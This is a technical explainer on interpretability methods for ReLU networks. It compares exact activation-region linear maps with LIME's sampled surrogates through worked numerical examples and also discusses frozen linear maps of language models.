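# Exact Activation-Region Maps and Sampled Local Surrogates as Explanations of ReLU Networks

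## ReLU networks, activation regions and local linear explanations

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden neurons apply the rectified linear unit, the function max(0, z). Its input space splits into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the network computes an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Anyone who has the network's weights can therefore explain a prediction by working out exactly which affine function applies at that input. The more common practice is to explain the prediction without using these pieces. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), queries a model on perturbed copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the outputs. Both methods produce a list of feature weights, and the two lists can differ, sometimes even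 in the sign of a weight.

### Neurons, patterns and regions

A hidden neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a bias to get a total, z. If z is above 0, the neuron is on and outputs z. Otherwise, it is off and outputs 0.

One input and two hidden neurons are enough to see what follows from this. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

The first neuron is active when x > 0, and the second when x > 1. Below 0, both are inactive and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, and the output rises with slope 1 to a peak of 1 at x = 1. Above 1, the second neuron adds a slope of −2, so the output falls with slope −1, crossing zero at x = 2 and continuing to decrease.

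| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | on | off | x | +1 |
| x > 1 | on | on | 2 − x | −1 |

The on/off entries in each row form an activation pattern, which lists which hidden neurons are on and off for a given input. All inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, and the affine function that the network applies throughout that region is its region map. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N regions (*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, 2014). The example has two neurons but only three of the four possible regions, because the missing pattern (first neuron off, second on) would need an x both below 0 and above 1. When the network has a single input variable, the regions are always intervals, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly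 Few Activation Patterns*. Each neuron in a single hidden layer can then add only one endpoint.

The same structure holds with thousands of inputs and many layers. The switching of neurons is the only source of nonlinearity in a ReLU network, as Cheng, Na and Li (2026) put it in *REALM*. Fix every switch, and an "on" neuron passes z along unchanged while an "off" neuron passes along 0. Each layer is then affine, and a chain of affine functions is itself affine. (In a deep network the region map comes from multiplying the weight matrices together with the "off" neurons struck out.)

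Each region is convex because it is the set of inputs that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. For a neuron in the first layer, being on is a linear inequality in the input, and so is being off, so each state holds on one side of a flat cut through the input space. A second-layer neuron's z is not affine over the whole space, but it is affine among inputs that share a first-layer pattern, so within that set its state also adds one linear inequality. The same argument applies to each later layer. Any set defined by such a list is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved the result this way in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*.

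*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small example of the second step. Its network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. In one activation pattern, the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off. For the first layer, this pattern requires x > 0 and y > 0. The first neuron of the second layer then has pre-activation y − x, so it is on only when y > x. The region is therefore the wedge 0 < x < y, and the network's output there is (y − x) − y = −x.

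Many authors call the regions convex polytopes. Strictly, a polytope is bounded, and many regions, including that wedge, are not, but the looser usage does no harm. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in use. Their example network has seven activation regions but only three linear regions under some of these definitions, because neighbouring activation regions can share one affine function. Crossing a region boundary therefore does not always change the region map, although it does at both boundaries in f.

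### Logits and probabilities

In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Inside an activation region, the logits are affine in the input, but the probabilities are not, because softmax is nonlinear.

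Suppose f is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" is always 0. The probability of "yes" is then 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is about 0.52 at x = 0.1 and 0.71 at x = 0.9. Both inputs lie in the middle region, where the logit has slope +1, but the slope of the probability is about 0.25 at the first input and 0.21 at the second. A single weight therefore describes the logit exactly across the region, but not the probability.

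This matters when comparing methods because they often explain different outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues set LIME up to explain the class probability, whereas the region map describes the logit. When Chu and colleagues compared LIME's linear models with a network's predictions on clothing images, some of LIME's outputs were below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Part of that mismatch comes from fitting a straight line to a bounded curve and has little to do with regions. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, report each feature's contribution to the logit and to the probability separately. For the running example, it is simplest to leave out softmax and explain f itself.

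### What a feature weight is for

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists the patient's symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor has knowledge of flu that the model may lack, and can use the list to decide whether to trust the prediction.

For numerical features, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, interpret a weight more literally, as an estimate of how much the prediction would change if the feature rose by one. At x = 0.9, for example, f = 0.9 and the slope is +1. Raising x to 0.95 raises the output by 0.05, matching the slope. Raising x by a full unit to 1.9 should then give 1.9, but the network outputs 0.1. This what-if interpretation is exact inside the region but not guaranteed beyond it,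 and x = 0.9 is only 0.1 from the edge. Barua and colleagues, who present exact what-if analysis as a main benefit of the region map, therefore measure the distance from each input to the nearest boundary.

A local linear explanation is a linear function that stands in for the network near one input. It can be the region map or a local surrogate, which is a simple model fitted to the network's outputs on samples drawn around the input. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's behaviour "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted", so the explanation depends heavily on what counts as the vicinity. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) make this precise by defining the explanation as the simple model with the smallest expected error, given a distribution of perturbed inputs (the neighbourhood), a class of simple models and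 a measure of error.

A surrogate's weights directly describe the surrogate, and only indirectly the model it approximates. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of models that judge whether images are authentic, points out that LIME first approximates the model and then interprets the approximation, so its weights are meaningful only if the approximation is good. The quality of the approximation therefore needs to be measured.

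### Four yardsticks

Point faithfulness means matching the network's value and slope at the explained input. Plumb and colleagues use a weaker measure, point-fidelity, which compares only values, so every line through the point (0.9, 0.9) gets a perfect score, even one with slope −5. Requiring the right slope as well leaves only the line y = x, which is the region map. More generally, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) prove in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* that the region map's weights equal the gradient of the network's output before softmax at any input that does not lie on a boundary.

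Neighbourhood faithfulness means a small average error over a stated neighbourhood, and it can rank explanations in the opposite order. Let the neighbourhood be three equally likely inputs, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4, where f equals 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. The line y = x is exact at the first two and too high by 0.8 at the third, so its average squared error is about 0.21. The least-squares line through the three points has slope 0.2 and an average squared error of about 0.04. But at 0.9 that line gives 0.63 where the network gives 0.9, and its slope is a fifth of the true one. Neither error means much without its neighbourhood, because y = x has no error if the three inputs are instead 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95.

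The other two measures concern how much an explanation changes. Seed stability is how little it changes when recomputed for the same input with new random samples. Barua and colleagues tested this by running each method with 50 random seeds and checking, among other things, how often the top-ranked feature changed. Computing a region map involves no random samples, so no method can score higher on seed stability.

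Input stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Plumb and colleagues average the squared difference between the explanation at x and the explanations at nearby points. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) use a stricter criterion, Lipschitz continuity, which requires a constant L such that the explanation never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. The region map of f is not Lipschitz continuous. Its slope is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, but it is +1 at 0.99 and −1 at 1.01. Inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together and still have these different slopes, so no finite L satisfies the condition. This is not clearly a flaw in the explanation, because the network's own slope also jumps there.

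Neither kind of stability alone makes an explanation useful. A method that returned slope 0 for every input would be perfectly stable but useless for explaining f at inputs above 0.

### The input 0.9

At x = 0.9 the network's output is increasing, but it starts to decrease at x = 1. One position is that the explanation should report the increase. *Regional Explanations* (2026) treats the coefficients of the region's linear model as the locally important variables, which gives +1 at x = 0.9. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that a network's derivative may fluctuate sharply over small distances, in which case the gradient at one point is less informative than an average of the gradients around it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and argues that a single pointwise explanation reveals nothing about a model's decision function unless we also know that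 the function is simple or the explanation is locally stable. For example, a coefficient of +1 at x = 0.9 is consistent with both f and a function that increases forever.

The trend also has a problem, because it depends on how far one looks. From half a unit below 0.9 to half a unit above, f goes from 0.4 to 0.6, an average slope of +0.2. From one and a half units below to one and a half above, it goes from 0 to −0.4, an average slope of about −0.13. Han and colleagues proved more generally that when the simple models cannot reproduce the network, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well will fit some other neighbourhood badly. Høyheim and colleagues describe exact coefficients and fitted surrogates as serving "complementary but different explanatory goals", which is fair, but a user who asks for an explanation usually gets one list of weights. This leaves open whether an explanation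 at 0.9 should report the slope of +1 or the trend around 0.9.

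## The case for the exact map: report the linear function the network applies

The network f applies the function y = x at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Advocates of the region map would therefore report a slope of +1 and an intercept of 0 at 0.9, because that calculation produced the output. They hold that an explanation should state what the model computes, and that inputs that go through the same computation should get the same explanation.

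Chu and colleagues required the explanations from their method, OpenBox, to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs. Later advocates had more practical reasons. Barua and colleagues designed Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning) with debugging in mind, where someone who asks the same question twice needs the same answer. Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *PICE*, note that exact explanations are "defined unequivocally" and propose them for regulatory standards. A bank and its regulator would then compute the same weights for the same loan decision. Høyheim and colleagues object to "using approximations to explain other approximations".

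The region map does not quite meet the consistency requirement as Chu and colleagues word it, because its slope jumps between similar inputs such as 0.99 and 1.01. It does guarantee the narrower principle that inputs receive the same explanation when the network applies the same computation to them. That principle is easier to defend, but it seldom applies when inputs rarely share a region. Barua and colleagues found that networks trained on raw images of handwritten digits put almost every image in a region of its own.

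### From the weights to the map

The computation starts with an ordinary forward pass. Each hidden neuron gets a 1 if its z is above 0 and a 0 otherwise. The 1s and 0s of the first hidden layer form the diagonal of a matrix S₁, whose other entries are 0, and those of the second hidden layer form S₂ in the same way. Multiplying by one of these masks keeps the values of the neurons marked 1 and sets the rest to 0, which is all that ReLU does at this input.

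Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the biases. A network with two hidden layers then computes

h₁ = S₁(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = S₂(W₂h₁ + b₂)

output = W₃h₂ + b₃

Substituting each line into the next gives output = Ax + D, with

A = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁

D = W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃

The matrix A sums the contributions of all paths from an input to an output that run only through "on" neurons. D sums the biases after each has passed through the layers that follow it. Each additional layer adds one mask and one weight matrix. Chu and colleagues state the result for any piecewise linear activation. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies a negative z by a small constant, which replaces the zeros in the mask.

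For a case with numbers, take a network g with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1

z₂ = −x₁ + x₂

z₃ = ReLU(z₁) + 4·ReLU(z₂) − 2

g = 2·ReLU(z₃) + 1

The input (2, 1) gives z₁ = 3, z₂ = −1 and z₃ = 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, so g = 3. Only the second neuron is off.

| Neuron | z at (2, 1) | State | z as a function of the input in this region |
|---|---|---|---|
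| 1 (first layer) | 3 | on | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| 2 (first layer) | −1 | off | −x₁ + x₂ |
| 3 (second layer) | 1 | on | x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 |

To get A, we multiply the output weight 2 by the second-layer weights (1, 4), which gives (2, 8). The mask S₁ turns this into (2, 0), and multiplying by the first-layer weights gives A = (2, 4). The biases add up to 2·(−1) + 2·(−2) + 1 = −5. The region map is 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and at (2, 1) it gives 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, which matches the network's output. The weight of 4 on the second neuron is the largest in the network, but it has no effect on this map because that neuron is off.

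### The weights are the gradient of the logits

An input that is not on a boundary has a small neighbourhood inside its own region, so the formula Ax + D holds throughout that neighbourhood. The derivative of Ax + D is A, so each row of A is the gradient of one logit at that input. The weights can therefore be computed as gradients, without special software.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in training, multiplies the same masked matrices from the output end, as in the calculation of (2, 4) above. One forward pass and one backward pass per output therefore give all the weights. Subtracting the weighted inputs from the output gives the intercept, which for g is 3 − (2·2 + 4·1) = −5. A saliency map shades each pixel by the gradient of a class score. In a ReLU network, those gradients are the weights of the region map, so the saliency map shows the linear function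 the network applies, without its intercept.

The missing intercept matters if the features' contributions need to add up to the output. At (2, 1) the two features contribute 4 each, a total of 8, but the output is 3. One fix is to train the network without biases, so that D is 0 and the weights times the inputs equal the output exactly. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) recommends this for genetic data and reports no loss of performance. But removing the biases limits what a ReLU network can compute, because doubling its input then always doubles its output. A bias-free network could not compute f, since f(1) = 1 but f(2) = 0.

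Arcadia Science also averaged these gradients over a test set of simulated genetic data and recovered the true additive effect of each gene. So even people who prefer exact maps average them when the question is about a population rather than one input.

### OpenBox: a growing table of maps and inequalities

A network can have far too many possible activation patterns to list, so OpenBox records only those that inputs produce. It goes through the training inputs one at a time, running the network forward on each and reading off the activation pattern. If the pattern is not yet in its table, OpenBox computes and stores the region map and the inequalities that define the region. Later inputs with unseen patterns can extend the table in the same way.

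OpenBox's published algorithm processes only the activation patterns that occur in the data. Barua and colleagues mistakenly list it as a method that must enumerate every region, and they present Re3 as the alternative that needs less computation. For a single prediction, the two methods need nearly the same amount.

That work is modest for small networks. Chu and colleagues measure it in scalar multiplications. One of their networks has 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28-by-28 image), hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, and 2 outputs. By their formulas, finding the pattern takes 6,288 multiplications and building the map takes 15,700. Even if all 8,000 training images had different patterns, the total would be about 176 million, which is little for a modern computer. Wide layers require far more work. With 784 inputs, each pair of adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons adds about 785 million multiplications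 per pattern. A backward pass needs only about a million for the same pair, so computing the gradient takes less work if someone wants only the weights of a few logits.

The longer computation also gives an affine formula for each hidden neuron, and these formulas show why an input lies in its region. For g at (2, 1), the last column of the table gives three conditions: x₁ + 2x₂ > 1, x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ > 3. The third condition implies the first, and OpenBox deletes such redundant conditions. The full explanation is then "2x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, as long as x₂ is at most x₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ is above 3".

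Reporting the conditions along with the slope partly addresses the complaint that a slope of +1 at x = 0.9 is misleading. A user given only the slope would not know that the function peaks 0.1 away. With the conditions, 0 < x ≤ 1, the user can see that the rule changes at 1, although not what the new rule is.

Chu and colleagues show what the conditions look like in a network that classifies photographs as coats or pullovers. They trained it with a penalty that favours sparse, non-negative weights. One region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so a single linear classifier handled almost the whole data set. The next largest held 42 images and differed in one condition, that a particular first-layer neuron was off. Because the weights are non-negative, this condition simply means that the images are dark where the neuron has positive weights. It would be harder to interpret with weights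 of mixed sign. The list of conditions can also get long, since each hidden neuron contributes one before the deletions.

Villani and colleagues use the maps and the conditions together to find the smallest change to an input that would change the decision, such as the smallest rise in salary that would get a mortgage approved. Within one region the decision boundary is flat, so they can find the nearest point on it exactly, and comparing all regions gives the nearest point overall. Guaranteeing this result requires decomposing the entire network. They also offer a faster variant that decomposes only the regions next to the input. The search can cross region boundaries because it uses the maps of many regions, which would not be possible with a single map.

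### What "exact" covers

The map is exact only for the logits, and only for inputs inside the region. According to the map, raising x₁ by 0.5 from (2, 1) should raise g by 1, and g does rise from 3 to 4. Raising x₂ by 2 from the same point should give 11, but the network outputs 19. This change makes x₂ larger than x₁, which switches on the second neuron. The map in that region is −6x₁ + 12x₂ − 5, so the weight on x₁ has changed from positive to negative.

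Barua and colleagues accept this limit and try to measure it. They trained a network with three hidden layers to classify iris flowers from four standardised measurements. By their measure, half of the test flowers lay within 0.109 of a boundary, and only 6.7% could move 0.5 without leaving their region. If these figures are right, the linear function gives exact what-if answers only for small changes to most flowers.

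The numbers are rough, however, because their formula divides a neuron's z by the length of that neuron's own weight vector. For a first-layer neuron, this gives a distance between inputs, but for a deeper neuron it gives a distance between outputs of the previous layer. For the third neuron in g, the formula gives 1/√17, or about 0.24. The input would actually have to move 1/√5, or about 0.45, and computing that distance requires the weights in the last column of the table. In another network, the formula could overestimate the distance instead.

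The map's exactness does not extend to contributions to probabilities. Re3 multiplies each feature's contribution to the logits by the slope of softmax and calls the result an exact contribution to the probability. The slope is exact at the input, but the result is a linear approximation. Suppose again that f is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" is 0. At x = 0.9 the slope of the probability is about 0.206, so x's contribution is 0.9 × 0.206, or about 0.185. But moving x from 0 to 0.9 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.711, a change of 0.211.

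*IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a language model's predictions to its layers, makes the same point that additive methods work on logits but not on probabilities. It instead adds up gradients along a path rather than using a single gradient. For f, adding up the slope of the probability from 0 to 0.9 does give 0.211, but the result depends on where the path starts and no longer describes a single affine function.

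Reading one class's weights alone, as OpenBox does when it takes each row of A as the features of one class, can also be misleading. Suppose the two logits are 5x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − x₂. Then x₁ has the largest weight in both rows, but changing it doesn't change the prediction, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2x₂. Subtracting one row from the other fixes this, and the result is still exact.

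A person may still be unable to use the weights. Chu and colleagues concede that the 784 weights of their unconstrained coat-and-pullover network are "cluttered" and may be hard to understand. When they added a penalty that favors non-negative and sparse weights, a picture of the weights highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, and test accuracy barely changed (86.7% against 86.8%). They could then see that the network had mistaken one coat for a pullover because a scattered mosaic pattern on the cloth matched more of the pullover weights. But the penalty produces a different network, so it does not help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

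For images, Barua and colleagues used convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, to reduce each picture to 128 features, and applied Re3 only to the layers after that. The resulting weights are exact for the 128 features, but the features themselves still need explaining.

### Language models have no regions to report

A more basic objection is that much of modern AI does not use ReLU networks. Language models are mostly transformers, which use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. They also use attention, which mixes information between words with weights that depend on the words themselves. These functions curve, so in general the model is not affine on any region. Chu and colleagues left smooth activations to future work, and Barua and colleagues say that splitting such functions into affine pieces always loses information.

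Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, found a way to get a linear map anyway. Many of these operations multiply the input by a factor that itself depends on the input. ReLU multiplies z by a mask, and the smooth activation Swish multiplies z by sigmoid(z), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Attention multiplies a linear function of the words by a set of mixing weights, and normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes these factors at the values they took, and differentiates what is left. This gives one matrix for each token (a word or piece of a word), which he calls the detached Jacobian.

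Multiplying these matrices by the token vectors and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden showed this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian (the true derivative) does not reproduce the output. An eight-token text took about 10 seconds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

A region map is a good local explanation because it matches both the network's output and its slope, but this frozen map of a language model does not match both. For Swish at z = 2, the sigmoid is about 0.88, so the output is about 1.76 and the frozen map is "0.88 times z". If z rises to 2.1, the true output rises by about 0.109, but the frozen map rises by only 0.088 because it leaves out the growth in the sigmoid. The frozen map therefore has the right value at z = 2 but the wrong slope. Multiplying z by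 the true derivative, about 1.09, gives the right slope but the wrong value, 2.18 instead of 1.76. A ReLU mask stays constant under small changes, so freezing it preserves both the value and the slope.

The final version of Golden's paper says that the model is "not piecewise linear but 'pointwise' linear", and that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. (An earlier version had a stronger title, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*.) He argues that a language model's inputs are words, so there is little need to know what happens between them. That is partly reasonable, but the natural question about a text is what would happen with a different word, and the frozen map is not guaranteed to answer that either. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) concludes that detached Jacobians "cannot characterize perturbation sensitivity or stability",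 and uses true Jacobians for those purposes.

The frozen map also depends on what we choose to freeze. Suppose a model multiplies two quantities, a = 2 and b = 3, to get 6. Freezing a gives all the credit to b, and freezing b gives it all to a. A third convention, the half rule, lets half of each quantity vary and credits each with 3. All three conventions reproduce the 6. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) applies the half rule to attention, whereas Golden freezes the mixing weights entirely. There are many such conventions, since *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that a family of attribution rules amounts to multiplying the input by a gradient with modified non-linear layers.

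Infinitely many matrices take a given non-zero vector to a given output, so matching the network's output at one input is weak evidence that a map is the right one. *DifFRACT* (2026), which freezes parts of an image-generating transformer, adds a correction term that makes this match exact by definition. A region map has to match the network throughout a region, and only one affine function can do that.

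Frozen maps may still be informative about what a model represents. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden took the directions that the matrices amplify most and translated them back into words. In the later layers of a Qwen model, these included "bridge", "highway" and "only", and the model's prediction was "only". He also mixed the output of the matrices from the phrase "The Golden Gate" into the processing of other sentences. A Qwen model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden counts this as validation, but he describes it as a pilot and shows three examples. The test also applies the matrices to a sentence they were not computed for, where they need not reproduce the model's behaviour. The result suggests that the matrices contain information about the bridge, but it does not show that they explain a prediction.

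Other researchers keep the true derivative but do not try to reproduce the output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies how information moves between layers using the Jacobian lens, which averages true Jacobians over many texts. The average describes how the model tends to respond across those texts, but it is not the exact derivative for any one of them.

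## The case for the sampled surrogate: describe how the model behaves around the input

People who have to act on a prediction often cannot see the model's weights, and the changes they ask about are rarely tiny. A loan applicant may ask how a higher income would have changed the decision. A doctor may ask what the model would have predicted if the patient had not reported a headache. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to address such questions for any model that can be queried.

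They also wanted explanations that a person can understand, and they argued that a linear function does not guarantee this. If hundreds of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can take in why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. The features may also mean nothing to the reader. Many text classifiers work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode words, and knowing the weight on the 57th number doesn't help a reader. An explanation can instead use different features from the model's, such as whether a word appears in the text.

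The region map often meets neither requirement. It needs the weights, it exists only for piecewise linear networks, and it uses whatever features the network uses. It can also leave out what the user wanted to know. At x = −0.1 the region map of f is the constant 0, so x gets no weight, although raising x by 1 would raise the output to 0.9. Random forests, which average many decision trees, are an extreme case because their output changes only in jumps, so their gradient is 0 almost everywhere. A method that samples inputs further away can still detect which features matter.

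### How LIME gets from queries to weights

LIME first chooses interpretable features, which in the simplest case are 1 if a part of the input is present and 0 if it is absent. It then makes copies of the input with parts removed at random, and runs the model on each copy. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from these features, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the coefficients.

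Ribeiro and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. For a model f and a candidate surrogate s, LIME looks for the s that minimises

L(f, s, π) + Ω(s), where L(f, s, π) = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − s(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbed copies. The model takes each copy as a full input z, and the surrogate takes it as a list z′ of 1s and 0s. The squared difference is the surrogate's error on that copy. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/w²) is the copy's weight, where D(x, z) is its distance from the original input x and w is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at x and falls towards 0 with distance, faster when w is smaller.

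Ω(s) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 0 if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity otherwise, which rules out longer explanations. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly 0, and then fit the selected ones by weighted least squares. By default, the published software instead fits the final model by ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but does not normally set any to 0, so a separate selection step keeps the explanation short.

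The network g from the previous section is small enough that we can try every possible copy of the input. We use the input (2, 1) and remove a feature by setting it to 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | Input to g | Output of g | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| kept | removed | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| removed | kept | (0, 1) | 7 | 6 |
| removed | removed | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |

If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is 2 − 2z₁ + 4z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a removed one. The coefficient of z₁ is the average output with x₁ kept (2) minus the average with x₁ removed (4). The surrogate is off by 1 on every copy, including the original.

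Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations like this. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the students saw no other kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME works better than a region map.

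"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested LIME on models trained to classify each product review using at most ten words, which were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A gradient-based method did worse, possibly because it took the gradients of a smooth approximation to the model. The test scored only which words LIME found, not the size or sign of their coefficients.

### Three sets of defaults

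The software handles tables, text and images quite differently. In the table below, d is the number of columns in the data.

| Data | A feature is 1 if... | Perturbed copies | Copies | Kernel width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | the value is in the same quarter of the training data as the input's | new values drawn from the training data's bins | 5,000 | 0.75·√d |
| Text | the word is present | random words deleted | 5,000 | 0.25 |
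| Images | the patch is visible | random patches hidden | 1,000 | 0.25 |

For text, LIME makes each altered copy by picking at random how many distinct words to delete and then which ones, removing every occurrence of each. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that a copy's weight then depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. By their formula, a copy missing half of the text's distinct words has a weight of about 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has a weight of about 0.02.

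For images, the software divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. It then makes altered copies of the picture, hiding each patch with probability 1/2 by filling it with its average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). Almost every copy therefore lacks about half the picture. With 60 patches, a typical number in that paper's experiments, a sample of 1,000 copies will practically never include one that is only slightly altered. Users usually see the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

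LIME's samples for tables are even less local. By default, the software sorts each feature into four bins. For each feature, it draws a bin according to how often that bin occurs in the training data, then draws a value inside it, so the samples cover the whole range of the training data wherever the explained input lies. The documentation describes an option that centres numerical samples on the explained input instead of the mean of the training data. This option is off by default, and the source code of *lime tabular* shows that it has no effect when features are binned.

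Only the weights can make the explanation local, and they vary little with distance. The squared distance D² is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the input's. The code's kernel has an extra factor of 2, exp(−D²/(2w²)), with w = 0.75·√d for d features. A sample that matches the input in every feature has a weight of 1, a typical sample, which differs in three quarters of them, has about 0.51, and one that differs in all of them still has about 0.41. A default explanation for tabular data is therefore closer to a comparison with the whole data set than to a description of the model near one input.

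The running example shows what this comparison looks like. Suppose the training inputs for f are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The four bins meet at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the average outputs in them are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. For x = 0.9, LIME compares the average of 0.75 in the input's own bin with the average over the other three, about 0.42. It reports that "0.5 < x ≤ 1" has a coefficient of +0.33. (With only one feature, the kernel width makes no difference.)

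At x = 1.1, the coefficient is also +0.33, although the slope there is −1. The coefficients show that f is high in the middle of the data, which the slope at either input would not reveal, but they do not show that the output is rising at 0.9 and falling at 1.1.

Anyone who wants a slope can turn off the bins and centre the samples on the input, which gives something close to the Gaussian surrogate of the next section. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and ask researchers to report theirs. For LIME, the main assumption is which inputs count as the neighbourhood, so researchers who report only that they "used LIME" leave it out.

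### What LIME makes of a linear model

If the model is already linear, its slopes are known and LIME's answer can be checked against them. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, did this for a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables. They assumed that the training data follow a Gaussian distribution, and they weighted samples by their actual distance from the input. LIME's coefficients vary from run to run, but with enough samples they settle near fixed values. For a model with slope a in some feature, that value is

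coefficient = −a·θ / (α(1 − α))

The result supports LIME because the coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative a. A feature that the model ignores has a partial derivative of 0, so its coefficient is near 0.

The other factor is the problem. The distance weights turn the Gaussian of the samples into a narrower Gaussian, centred somewhere between the training mean and the input. α is the share of this narrower curve that lies in the input's bin. θ is the height of the curve at the bin's upper edge minus its height at the lower edge, multiplied by the curve's variance. The expression −θ/(α(1 − α)) is the feature's average value inside the bin minus its average value outside.

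If the curve is centred on the middle of the bin, it is equally high at both edges, so θ is 0. The feature then has the same average inside and outside the bin, and its coefficient is 0 however steep the slope is.

A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that equals 0.5 at the input falls in the bin from 0 to about 0.674, whose midpoint is 0.337. At kernel width w, the weighted curve is centred on 0.5/(1 + w²), which equals the midpoint when w is about 0.70. At that width the feature's coefficient in the explanation is zero, and at smaller widths it has the opposite sign to the slope.

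Garreau and von Luxburg showed that a surrogate's coefficients depend on the kernel width, using the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction at the explained input is generally wrong, even though the model is linear. The surrogate uses only the fact that the input is in its bin, so it cannot reproduce the exact value.

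*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) then analysed the software's default procedure, in which the weights depend only on the bins. For a linear model, a feature's coefficient is now its slope multiplied by the amount by which the feature's average in the input's bin exceeds the mean of its averages in the other bins. The paper gives the default kernel width as √(0.75d), whereas the code has 0.75·√d, but the width does not affect these coefficients.

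For data spread evenly between −10 and 10, four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input of 1 is in the third bin, which averages 2.5. The other three bins average about −0.83, so the coefficient is about 3.3 times the slope. For an input of −1, it is about −3.3 times the slope. With five bins, both inputs are in the middle bin. That bin averages 0, and so do the other four together, so the coefficient is 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg went from four bins to five in a similar experiment, all ten coefficients of a linear model dropped to nearly 0.

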